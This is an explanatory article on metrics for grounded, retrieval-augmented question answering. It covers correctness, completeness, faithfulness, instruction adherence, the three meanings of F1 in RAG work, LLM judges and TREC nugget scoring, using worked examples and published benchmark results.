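# Metrics for grounded question answering: correctness, completeness, instruction adherence and retrieval F1

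## How a grounded answer is produced and what can be scored

Grounded question answering means answering a question from a given set of documents, such as a company's files, so that a reader can check the answer against its sources. Most systems for this task use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component, the retriever, selects documents relevant to the question, and a large language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

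The retriever can miss the one document that matters, and the generator can misread a document in its prompt, leave out part of what the user wanted or ignore an instruction. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish these failures, so evaluators use several scores, each covering a different part of the process.

### From question to answer

The input has two parts, a question and a set of instructions. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from China Mobile, gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of third-quarter revenue by region. The user also gives instructions to use tables, to write "Data Unavailable" instead of estimating missing figures, and to cite both the audit report and the management report if they conflict. An answer can get every revenue figure right and still break all of these instructions.

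Before any question arrives, the operator prepares the document collection, using software to split each document into passages, or chunks, and index them. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) suggest chunks of 300 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a little overlap between neighbours. They also recommend two indexes, one for exact words, which is good at finding a product code, and one for meaning, which is good at finding a paraphrase. To build the meaning index, a neural network turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

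The system first turns the question into one or more search queries, sometimes splitting a complicated question into simpler ones. The retriever uses these queries to fetch a broad set of candidate passages. A slower, more accurate model then reorders the candidates, and only the highest-ranked ones go to the generator. Van Duijn and colleagues advise reordering about a hundred candidates and passing on six to twelve. Researchers write the length of such a list as k, so a score marked "@10" covers the first ten items. The generator receives the question, the instructions and the chosen passages as one long text and writes the answer, ideally with a citation for each claim. A well-built system also logs its queries and passages so that people can later check the answer against the passages.

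Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, an evaluation framework, compress all this into two functions. The retriever R takes the question q, the documents D and the number k, and returns k chunks. The generator G takes those chunks and the question, and returns the response m:

chunks = R(q, D, k)

m = G(chunks, q)

This notation doesn't include instructions. Each test item in the China Mobile benchmark consists of a question, a set of instructions and a bundle of documents. The documents are fetched in advance, so the benchmark tests the generator but not the retriever. Two benchmarks labelled "RAG" can therefore measure different parts of the pipeline.

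The generator can also answer from facts it learned in training, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the 2020 system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the right answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the retrieved text, but Lewis and colleagues also found signs that their generator knew some facts from training. That generator was small, with about 400 million parameters. Present-day generators have learned far more in training, so the share of answers they get right without any help from the documents has presumably grown.

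Newer systems also search in rounds. The model reads some passages, identifies what is still missing and searches again. "Retrieved" can then mean either everything the search returned or only what the model read. *RIT-RAG* (Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model first sees an outline of the sections around the search hits and then opens only the ones that look promising. The paper analyses the text that each method reads. A retrieval score computed on everything the search returned would differ, so a comparison between two systems has to use the same set for both.

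### What each score needs

Every score compares something the system produced with something else, and in practice the scores differ most in how much of that comparison material a person has to prepare. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the AI software company Onyx and is separate from the similarly named China Mobile work, provides a great deal of it. Each of its 500 questions has a gold answer, which is a reference answer treated as correct, and a list of the separate facts the answer should contain. Most questions also have gold documents, the ones a system needs to reach the answer. The retriever can't be scored on the thirty questions without gold documents, of which ten require a synthesis across the whole collection and twenty ask about something the collection does not contain.

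| Score | Part of the output | Yardstick | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Answer | Gold answer | Write a gold answer |
| Completeness | Answer | Required facts | List the facts |
| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer | Retrieved documents | None |
| Instruction adherence | Answer | Rules in the instructions | List the rules |
| Retrieval precision, recall, F1 | Retrieved documents | Gold documents | Label the documents |
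| Judged relevance | Retrieved documents | Question | None |

Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. Measuring it needs no reference material because the pipeline supplies both the answer and the documents. Judging whether each passage is relevant to the question needs none either, so an operator can compute both metrics on live traffic, where nobody has written gold answers. Instruction adherence takes slightly more work to score, but Miao and colleagues also do it without gold answers, using code for structural rules and a language model for rules about behaviour, such as how to handle missing evidence.

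The rows of the table are not fully separate, because evaluators can derive one kind of reference from another. Ru and colleagues have a language model break the gold answer into claims, so nobody has to write a fact list. They then count how many of those claims appear in the retrieved chunks, which scores the retriever without document labels. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the R programming language, logs the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and a reference answer, but no gold documents. It computes two retrieval metrics and two response metrics from this log.

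### Precision, recall and three measures called F1

Many of these scores use the same two fractions. An item is a hit if the system returned it and it is one of the wanted items.

precision = hits ÷ items returned

recall = hits ÷ items wanted

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a collection holds five relevant documents, and a retriever returns ten documents, of which three are relevant. Precision is 3/10, recall is 3/5, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.40. Their ordinary average would be 0.45. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two values, which matters most when they are far apart. For a question with one gold document in the Onyx collection of roughly 500,000, a retriever that returns the whole collection has perfect recall and a precision of 0.000002. The ordinary average for this useless system would be 0.5, while its F1 is about 0.000004.

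Precision and recall sometimes count different kinds of items. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering on company documents, computes precision over chunks and recall over whole gold documents. This is reasonable because retrievers return chunks and people label documents, but an F1 score computed from the two would mix units.

The larger trap is the name. "F1" stands for three different measures in the literature on RAG, depending on what the items are.

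Token F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the gold answer. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, established the method, which drops punctuation and articles, treats both answers as unordered bags of words, and computes F1 on their overlap. If a question has several gold answers, the highest score counts, and the final figure is the average over all questions. For one question in the dataset, two human answers were "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The pair scores zero on exact match. With the longer phrase as the gold answer, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and token F1 is 0.67. *CDS4RAG* (2026) still scores generated answers this way.

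Claim F1 scores an answer by its individual claims. Ru and colleagues define precision as the share of the answer's claims that the gold answer supports, and recall as the share of the gold answer's claims that the answer supports. *MM-BizRAG* (2026) splits answers into claims and checks them in one language model call to save cost and time, and mainly reports recall.

Retrieval F1 counts documents or passages. It compares what the retriever returned with the gold documents and involves no answer at all.

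Token F1, claim F1 and retrieval F1 can differ widely for the same answer. In an invented example, the gold answer is "The bridge opened in May 1932", and the system writes "The bridge opened in June 1932". Ignoring the article, four of the five words match, so token F1 is 0.8. The answer's only claim is false, so claim F1 is 0. The retriever returned only the one relevant document, so retrieval F1 is 1. A paper could calculate any of these scores correctly and report it as "F1".

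### Judges and correlations

A short program can match words or document identifiers, but it cannot tell whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim. For that, evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score an answer or a document. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) defines its judge as a function that takes the question, the gold answer and the generated answer, and outputs 1 if the two answers are consistent in meaning and 0 otherwise. The judge in *WinSyn* scores retrieval. It receives the question and the retrieved chunks, marks each chunk relevant or irrelevant and gives a brief reason. *Tursio Database Search* (2026) traces the method to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, in which strong models agreed with human preferences between chat assistants more than 80% of the time. Some of any such agreement is due to chance, since two judges who both approve of most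 answers will often agree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. A judge-based score therefore depends on the judge model, so *chATLAS* (2026), on an assistant for the ATLAS physics experiment, reports the judge and its settings next to the results.

Researchers use a correlation coefficient to test whether a judge's scores track human opinion, or whether better retrieval goes with better answers. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that two measures rise and fall together, a value near −1 means that one rises as the other falls, and a value near 0 means that neither pattern holds. *Statistics decrypted* explains that Pearson's coefficient measures a straight-line relation between the values, while Spearman's compares only their ranks.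 Kendall's tau, the easiest to interpret, is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a tau of 0.60, where 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. Five RAG systems make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.60 between a judge's ranking and a human one means that eight pairs are in the same order and two are reversed.

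None of the three coefficients measures whether the scores are at the right level. If a judge scores every answer one point too high, its scores still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. A coefficient calculated from only a few systems can also be large by chance. For example, Miao and colleagues found a Spearman-style coefficient of −0.50 between recognising conflicts in the documents and covering the required content across five models without extended reasoning, but reported no significant relationship.

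### An invented example

This made-up example is small enough to score by hand. An employee of a company with many offices asks, "Which three offices changed their leave policy in 2025, and when? Answer in a table and cite the policy documents."

The full answer contains six facts: three office names and three dates. They come from four gold documents, which are the policies for the Dublin, Lisbon and Oslo offices and a later amendment that corrects the date in the Oslo policy from 1 September to 1 October.

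The retriever returns five documents: the Dublin policy, the Lisbon policy, the Oslo policy, a guide to travel expenses and a notice about parking. The amendment is not among them. The generator writes a neat table from these five documents, with no citations.

| Office | Gold answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2025 |
| Lisbon | 1 June 2025 | 1 June 2025 |
| Oslo | 1 October 2025 | 1 September 2025 |

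The Oslo date matches the Oslo policy in the generator's prompt. If an examiner can give this answer only one mark, from 0 to 10, what should it be?

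## Correctness, and how it differs from support in the sources

The leave-policy answer has five of its six facts right, and everything in it matches the documents in the generator's prompt. Its correctness score depends only on how well it agrees with the gold answer. Evaluators measure that agreement in several ways, and the same answer can pass under one method and fail under another.

### Matching words and matching meaning

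Exact match scores an answer 1 if it matches the gold answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Systems that answer in full sentences therefore score badly. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models more factual, uses a looser rule that accepts any reply containing the gold answer. Full sentences can pass under this rule, but so can wrong answers that include the gold answer, such as a sentence saying that an event did not happen on the correct date.

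Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so a short wrong answer can score higher than a longer correct one. Suppose an employee asks only when the Oslo policy changed, and the gold answer is "1 October 2025". One system gives the right date in a full sentence, and another gives a three-word date with the wrong month.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new leave policy for the Oslo office took effect on 1 October 2025" | 3/12 | 3/3 | 0.40 |
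| "1 September 2025" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The wrong reply gets the higher score. Whenever a reply of n words contains the whole gold answer of g words, recall is 1 and precision is g/n, so

token F1 = 2g ÷ (g + n)

A correct thirty-word reply to this question would score 0.18. That is reasonable for a system that copies a short phrase out of a passage, as in SQuAD, where extra words are a fault, but it makes little sense for a chat assistant. Recall alone ranks the two replies correctly, although a reply that hedged by naming both months would also get full recall.

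Embedding similarity gives credit for different words with similar meanings. BERTScore, a common version, uses the language model BERT to turn each word into an embedding that depends on its context. It pairs each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text and computes precision, recall and F1 from the similarities. It therefore gives credit for matching "began" with "started", but also for matching "September" with "October", because the two months occur in similar contexts, even though the correct answer here depends on which month it is.

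An LLM judge can recognise the right date inside a long sentence and the wrong month inside a short one.

### Which scores agreed with people

Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, tested all of these methods against human judgement. They gave four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) questions from three datasets along with retrieved passages. They then sampled 1,200 answers for which the retriever had found the right passage. Two graduate students marked each answer correct or incorrect, and a third mark settled disagreements.

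People accepted 961 of the answers. Only 22% of those were correct under exact match, and their median token F1 was 0.33. Of 448 answers that people accepted despite a token F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were simply more elaborate than the gold answer.

In a separate test of faithfulness, the models received the right passage, and people marked whether it fully supported each reply. The passage fully supported 85% of 544 replies. The automatic scores in this test compared the reply with the passage instead of the gold answer. K-Precision, for example, is the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage. The table gives each method's Spearman correlation with the human marks.

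| Method | Correctness (reply against gold answer) | Faithfulness (reply against passage) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 | – |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| Token recall | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Token precision | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Recall was the best word-matching score for correctness, because a correct reply has to contain the gold answer but can contain more. Precision (K-Precision) was the best for faithfulness, because a faithful reply can leave out most of the passage as long as it stays within it. F1 was a poor choice for both because it also penalises words beyond the gold answer and passage content left out of the reply.

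The choice of metric also changed which model ranked higher. On Natural Questions, FiD, a small model trained specifically for the dataset, beat GPT-3.5 on token F1 by 53.9 to 16.2, but GPT-3.5 led on recall by 58.0 to 54.5.

Those judges are now several generations old, and newer work has strengthened the case for LLM judges. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested three open-weight judges, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, and all three correlated better with human marks than exact match or token F1 did. *ListQA* (2026) used answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and its judge's verdicts matched human ones on 92.8% of 3,313 list items. A word-overlap score with a cut-off matched them less often.

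Word overlap still works as a metric in some settings. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, most answers to the text questions were names. When word-overlap scores were averaged over each system's answers, they correlated with human judgement at above 0.85. On single answers, LLM judges did better than word overlap, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. An overlap score can therefore rank systems fairly well but be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

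*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with a program that converts numbers, dates, names and sets to a standard form before matching them. Over 10,890 answers, the program marked 46.8% correct and the judge 47.3%. The comparison left out free-text answers, which have no standard form. When the answer is a single date, a careful program may be enough.

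### What the judge's instructions decide

A judge needs a rule for grading answers that include material the question didn't ask for. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts a reply as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the gold answer, so a right answer that also includes a false remark can pass. *RAGentA* (2025) uses the scale from the SIGIR LiveRAG challenge, which gives 2 for a correct answer with no irrelevant material and 1 for a useful answer with some harmless irrelevant material. The Onyx benchmark grades answers only as correct or incorrect.

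*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) marks every answer twice, once in a relaxed mode and once in a strict mode. The relaxed mode judges the main answer and tolerates false or outdated side remarks that do not affect it. The strict mode fails an answer for any invented detail. The answer with the Oslo error would fail in both modes, because the date is part of what the employee asked for. If the table had been right but a footnote had given the wrong start date for the previous policy, the answer would have failed only in the strict mode.

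The choice of mode changed the rankings. Vu and colleagues prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, in two ways on questions about events before 2022. Showing the model a few solved examples raised strict accuracy by 36.1 points, while examples with written-out reasoning raised it by 26.9. In relaxed mode, the examples with reasoning produced the larger gain, 29.7 points compared with 21.9. Written-out reasoning helped the model reach the main answer but gave it more opportunity to invent details. On questions with a false premise, ChatGPT came first in strict mode and GPT-4 in relaxed mode.

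Grading numerical answers requires a tolerance. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a judge grade each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. One gold answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and a model had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, which didn't settle such cases, so the team added an acceptable range to each numerical gold answer. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738, anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

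*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports that the official grader for MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports, mishandled signs, units and precision. The replacement grader takes minus signs into account, allows unit conversions that fit the context and accepts extra decimal places if they are correct. The team also found errors in the gold answers, which cause correct responses to be marked wrong, and dropped 377 questions whose answers it could not settle from the source documents.

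An incorrect date, or any other value that changes over time, may once have been correct. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, labels an answer "outdated" if it matches an earlier version of the rule, and records how old the value is. It labels other incorrect answers "wrong". The Oslo date would be outdated under this scheme. The label is useful to whoever has to repair the system because it suggests a missing amendment rather than an invented date.

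### Declined answers and the price of a wrong one

If a judge can only mark replies correct or incorrect, "I don't know" gets the same mark as a confident falsehood, so there is no penalty for guessing. Many benchmarks therefore sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

The third class, "not attempted", needs a careful definition. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that its judge too often labelled bad replies "not attempted". The benchmark now counts gibberish as incorrect, along with refusals that rest on an invented excuse, such as a claim that no clear records exist. A refusal can also be a mistake when the answer is available. Adlakha and colleagues instructed their models to say "I don't know" if the passage did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 correctly did so for 98.4% of irrelevant passages, but it also did so for 47.4% of the passages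 that contained the answer.

Haas and colleagues combine the three classes into one figure, and they too call it F1. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over attempted questions. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it simplifies to

F1 = 2C ÷ (N + A)

If one system attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, its F1 is 0.60. If another attempts only 70 of them and gets 55 right, its F1 is 0.65, so the more cautious system scores higher with fewer correct answers. However, F1 is only a mild deterrent to guessing. By the formula, one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F1, which is about 32% for the cautious system.

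A direct penalty for wrong answers deters guessing more strongly. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Meta, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its "truthfulness" score is the average. The table shows the results, in percentages, for five commercial products of 2024, ordered by how often they gave a perfect or useful answer. One of the products, Meta SG, is Meta's own.

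| Product | Perfect or useful | Wrong | No answer | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 74.3 | 17.9 | 7.8 | 50.6 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 73.1 | 25.0 | 1.9 | 41.5 |
| Gemini Advanced | 70.9 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 49.3 |
| Perplexity.ai | 64.6 | 25.3 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| Meta SG | 62.2 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 41.4 |

When wrong answers are penalized, Gemini Advanced moves ahead of ChatGPT Plus, and Meta SG rises from last place to nearly tie with ChatGPT Plus, although it gave far fewer useful answers.

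The penalty for wrong answers can change whether retrieval appears to help. Without any documents, GPT-4 Turbo was right on 33.5% of questions and wrong on 13.5%, which gave it a truthfulness score of 20.0. With web pages and a database, it answered more questions and was right on 43.6%, but it was wrong on 30.1%, so its truthfulness score fell to 13.4.

Nothing makes −1 the proper price. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, use an adjustable penalty k:

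Q = share correct − k × share wrong

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and declining scores 0, a system that is right with probability p scores p − k(1 − p) on average when it answers. Answering is therefore better than declining only if p is above k/(k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1, 80% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 9. An operator can choose k by deciding the minimum probability of being correct at which the system should answer.

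The three authors work for CustomGPT.ai and tested its product against RAG services from OpenAI and Google, asking 1,000 questions three times each. Google's Gemini had the highest plain accuracy at 96.8%, followed by OpenAI at 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai at 86.6%. At k = 4, OpenAI led with 0.862, followed by Gemini with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai with 0.767. OpenAI's lead over Gemini narrowly missed the authors' threshold for statistical significance. At k = 9, Gemini was last.

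Gemini fell partly because the authors penalised any answer, even a true one, to the 18 questions with no answer in the collection. Without this rule, the published rates would still put OpenAI ahead of Gemini at k = 4 (0.87 to 0.85), but Gemini would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai at k = 9 (about 0.70 to 0.66). The penalty for wrong answers therefore explains the change at the top of the ranking, while the change at the bottom depends on penalising answers that the documents do not support, which is a matter of faithfulness.

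### Counting supported claims

RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, has a language model split the answer into separate claims and check each one against the retrieved documents.

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims in the answer

The retrieved policies support all six claims in the leave-policy answer, including the Oslo date, so faithfulness is 6/6. The answer is still incorrect because the retriever missed the amendment. The faithfulness formula does not include the gold answer, so it cannot detect this error.

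A claim can be correct or incorrect, and supported or unsupported by the sources, which gives four combinations. The two claims on the right of this table are variations on what the system wrote.

| | Retrieved documents support it | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with gold answer | Dublin, 1 March 2025 | Oslo, 1 October 2025 |
| Disagrees with gold answer | Dublin's neighbour in the table, Oslo, 1 September 2025 | Oslo, 1 November 2025 |

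*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples from Tencent's search engine of correct answers with and without support in the sources. One answer correctly said that the strongest vodka is 96% alcohol, and a document gave that figure. Another correctly said that 100 grams of ham sausage has about 212 kilocalories, but no document mentioned this. The generator may have drawn the figure from its training data or guessed it, and a user could not confirm it by checking the sources.

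Another answer stated that a seller who fails to deliver owes three to ten times the price. It repeated its document accurately, but the document was wrong about the law. The remaining answer, about sketching cubes, claimed without support from its sources that the exercise teaches students to combine square and round forms. Better documents would fix the legal answer, while fixing the claim about cubes would require a generator that keeps to its sources.

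Deciding what counts as support is harder than it looks from the formula. Ma and colleagues also discuss an answer that says Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, based on a document that gives 1949 as the year of publication. A lenient judge might count this claim as supported. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) requires names, places and dates to match exactly, and counts a partly supported claim as unsupported. On 100 artificial answers, many with deliberate faults, its average score was 0.40, compared with 0.52 for faithfulness in RAGAS.

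A bare refusal contains no claims, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0 and the evaluator has to decide how to score it. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, does not treat refusals or omissions as failures of faithfulness, because neither adds anything unsupported. This is consistent with the definition, but it means a system can get a perfect faithfulness score by saying very little.

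### How often correctness and support part ways

Choi and colleagues provide the most direct count of how often correctness and support differ. Ten models each answered 1,680 questions about a simulated retail business, and a separate judge, which did not see the gold answers, checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim. Of the 16,800 answers, 42.0% were correct and supported, 0.9% correct but unsupported, 24.7% incorrect but supported, and 32.4% incorrect and unsupported, so more than a third of the supported answers were incorrect.

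Some of those may be refusals, which are not counted separately. *Orbit AI* (2026), a study of question answering in companies, notes that a reply can be faithful but incorrect if it says that evidence is missing when the question had an answer. Even so, a high faithfulness score on business data is weak evidence that the answers are right.

The tiny share of correct but unsupported answers is probably due largely to the simulation, since no model could have learned an invented shop's sales figures in training. Models can answer questions about public facts without support from the documents, as the 18 unanswerable questions of Do Rosario and colleagues show. Across three rounds, each product had 54 chances to decline. Gemini answered 53 times and was right 33 times. OpenAI's product answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times, and each was right 6 times. A test of correctness alone would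 have counted all 45 right answers as successes, although the documents supported none of them. Answering without support would presumably produce far more errors on a company's private files, but Do Rosario and colleagues did not test that.

Bad sources cause the opposite problem, because a model that closely follows a misleading source can be faithful to it and still be wrong. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge political claims using Reddit posts, some of them misleading. Every system they tested did worse with the posts than with no documents. The test is harder than ordinary retrieval, since they labelled a post misleading if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict.

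Training for correct answers doesn't reliably produce faithful ones either. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined search agents that were rewarded only for the final answer during training. One of them, DeSA-7B, gave competitive answers on two datasets but scored below two rival agents on almost every measure of faithfulness. Those measures are broader than the claim count above because they cover the agent's written reasoning as well as its answer.

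An answer that cites sources can still be wrong. In tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers to questions that the collection could answer, and 98% of those wrong answers cited sources. A citation can also point to a document that supports the claim but played no part in producing it. For example, a model might write a sentence from memory and then attach a source that happens to agree. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) cites work by Wallat and colleagues, who found that in up to 57% of citations the model had not genuinely relied on the document.

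Comparing the answer with the cited text cannot detect this, because the two match. Jain and Vedam remove a passage, or replace it with one on the same topic that doesn't support the answer, and run the system again. On two sets of questions that require several documents, both changes substantially reduced correctness. If the answer stays the same without its source, the model may have taken the fact from another passage or from training.

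## Completeness: counting the facts an answer should contain

If the system had left Oslo out of its table, every remaining entry would have been correct and supported by the documents. The answer would still have been poor, because the employee asked about three offices. Completeness, the share of the required facts that an answer contains, measures this kind of failure.

### Scoring an answer against a list

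To score an answer, an assessor (a person or a language model) first lists the facts that a full answer should contain, using relevant documents or a gold answer. Evaluators call these facts nuggets. The assessor marks which nuggets are essential, then checks whether the answer contains each nugget on the list.

completeness = required facts found in the answer ÷ required facts

All six facts in the leave-policy question are essential, and the system's table gets only the Oslo date wrong, so completeness is 5/6, or 0.83. If the table left out the Oslo row, completeness would be 4/6, or 0.67. If it gave the Oslo date as "unknown", completeness would still be 0.83, although an employee would be better off with a missing date than a false one, so evaluators need to measure correctness as well.

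The two measures give different scores only when a question needs several facts. *KARL* (2026), a paper from Databricks on training search agents, uses nugget scoring for six sets of questions. Two of the sets have one nugget per question, so an answer is either right or wrong. Questions in another set, QAMPARI, require every item that meets a condition and have 14.7 nuggets on average.

### From definition questions to AutoNuggetizer

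Nugget scoring comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its early question answering tests used short factual questions, which assessors could mark right or wrong. Answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" needed partial credit. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot with 25 such questions and eight systems.

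Two assessors first gave each answer marks from 0 to 10 for content and organisation. Their rankings of the eight systems disagreed on 4 of the 28 possible pairs. The assessors then listed nuggets, which are facts they could judge as either present in an answer or absent from it, and marked some as "vital", meaning that a good answer had to contain them. Rankings based on these lists disagreed on only one pair, and those two systems had almost equal scores. TREC then included definition questions in its 2003 track as one of three question types with separate scores (Voorhees, 2003, *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*).

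People still had to check every answer by hand. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) automated this with Pourpre, which counts the word sequences shared by the answer and the nugget list. Its scores correlated well with human judgement, though it had the usual limits of word matching.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for the whole procedure. Its system, AutoNuggetizer, scored answers in the TREC 2024 RAG track, which had 301 questions from Bing search logs and a limit of 400 words per answer. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade.

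AutoNuggetizer starts from documents that people or another model have judged at least related to the question. GPT-4o reads them in batches and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each one to twelve words long, in order of importance. It then labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", the second meaning useful but not essential, and the program keeps the first 20. Finally, GPT-4o reads the answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The track's main score gives no credit for partial support:

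strict vital score = vital nuggets fully supported ÷ vital nuggets

NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list from scratch and about an hour to edit one that AutoNuggetizer had drafted.

### How closely automatic and human scores agreed

Pradeep and colleagues compared the fully automatic scores with human ones for 45 runs, TREC's term for sets of answers. On 36 questions where people had edited the model's lists and checked the answers, Kendall's tau between the two rankings of runs was 0.887, which means that about 94% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. On another 20 questions, where people had written the lists themselves, tau was 0.727. The smaller sample explains part of the drop, since tau for the edited lists was 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions. The editing may explain another part, because an assessor who starts from the model's draft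 is likely to end up with a similar list.

Agreement was much lower within individual questions. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each question, the average tau against the edited condition was 0.490, so roughly a quarter of the pairs of runs were in the wrong order. The average tau rose to 0.662 when people supplied the lists and the model only checked the answers. They consider the automatic version good enough to compare systems but inadequate for finding out what went wrong in a particular answer.

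The 2025 track used longer requests of two or three sentences, often covering several topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports human scores for 20 runs on 22 requests. The best run contained 39% of the vital nuggets. The automatic checker, now GPT-4.1, gave all 20 runs higher scores than people did on the same edited lists. By the published figures, the average rose from about 0.25 to 0.34. The ranking changed much less, with 14 of the 190 pairs of runs switching places, including the top two, which gives a tau of about 0.83. Agreement on the strict vital score was weakest when models also wrote the lists and chose the relevant documents.

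The 2024 checker, GPT-4o, erred in the opposite direction. On the edited lists, people marked 35.6% of nuggets as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked only 27.2% because it labelled many more as partly supported. A score of 0.50 from one checker is therefore not comparable with a 0.50 from people or from a different checker.

TREC now tests automatic judges. Entrants in its 2026 Auto-Judge track receive all the runs from another track and have to predict a score for each. Submissions closed on 14 October 2026.

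### Claim precision, recall and F1

RAGChecker uses the claims in the gold answer as its list of required facts. Ru and colleagues compute

precision = response claims that the gold answer supports ÷ response claims

recall = gold claims that the response supports ÷ gold claims

and combine the two as claim F1. Recall is the term that measures completeness. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) reads the scores this way, with precision as the measure of correctness.

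The leave-policy answer makes six claims, five of them correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.83. If the system had left out the Oslo row, precision would be 4/4, recall 4/6 and F1 0.80. F1 is slightly higher for the table with the false date than for the one with no false statements because the Oslo row also contains a correct office name. An operator who cares more about false dates than missing facts would have to look at precision separately.

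Two further measures divide the responsibility for missing facts between the retriever and the generator:

claim recall = gold claims found in the retrieved chunks ÷ gold claims

context utilization = gold claims found in both the chunks and the response ÷ gold claims found in the chunks

For any one question, multiplying them gives the part of recall that the documents account for. The rest consists of gold claims that the response contains but the chunks do not:

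recall = claim recall × context utilization + (gold claims in the response but not in the chunks ÷ gold claims)

In the leave-policy example, claim recall is 5/6 and context utilization is 5/5. The generator used every required fact it received, so the answer is incomplete only because the retriever missed one.

The best of the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested in 2024 combined GPT-4 with a retriever called E5-Mistral, and it lost more of the required claims in generation than in retrieval. The retriever found 83.5% of the required claims (claim recall), and GPT-4 included 60.4% of those it received (context utilization). Overall recall was 53.0%. A better retriever could have done little about the claims that GPT-4 received but left out.

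RAGChecker also sorts the response's incorrect claims by where they came from. The figures below are for the same system, and each is a share of all the claims in the response.

| Measure | Incorrect claims counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Found in a chunk that also holds a gold claim | 28.9% |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Found in a chunk with no gold claim | 3.5% |
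| Hallucination | Found in no retrieved chunk | 5.7% |

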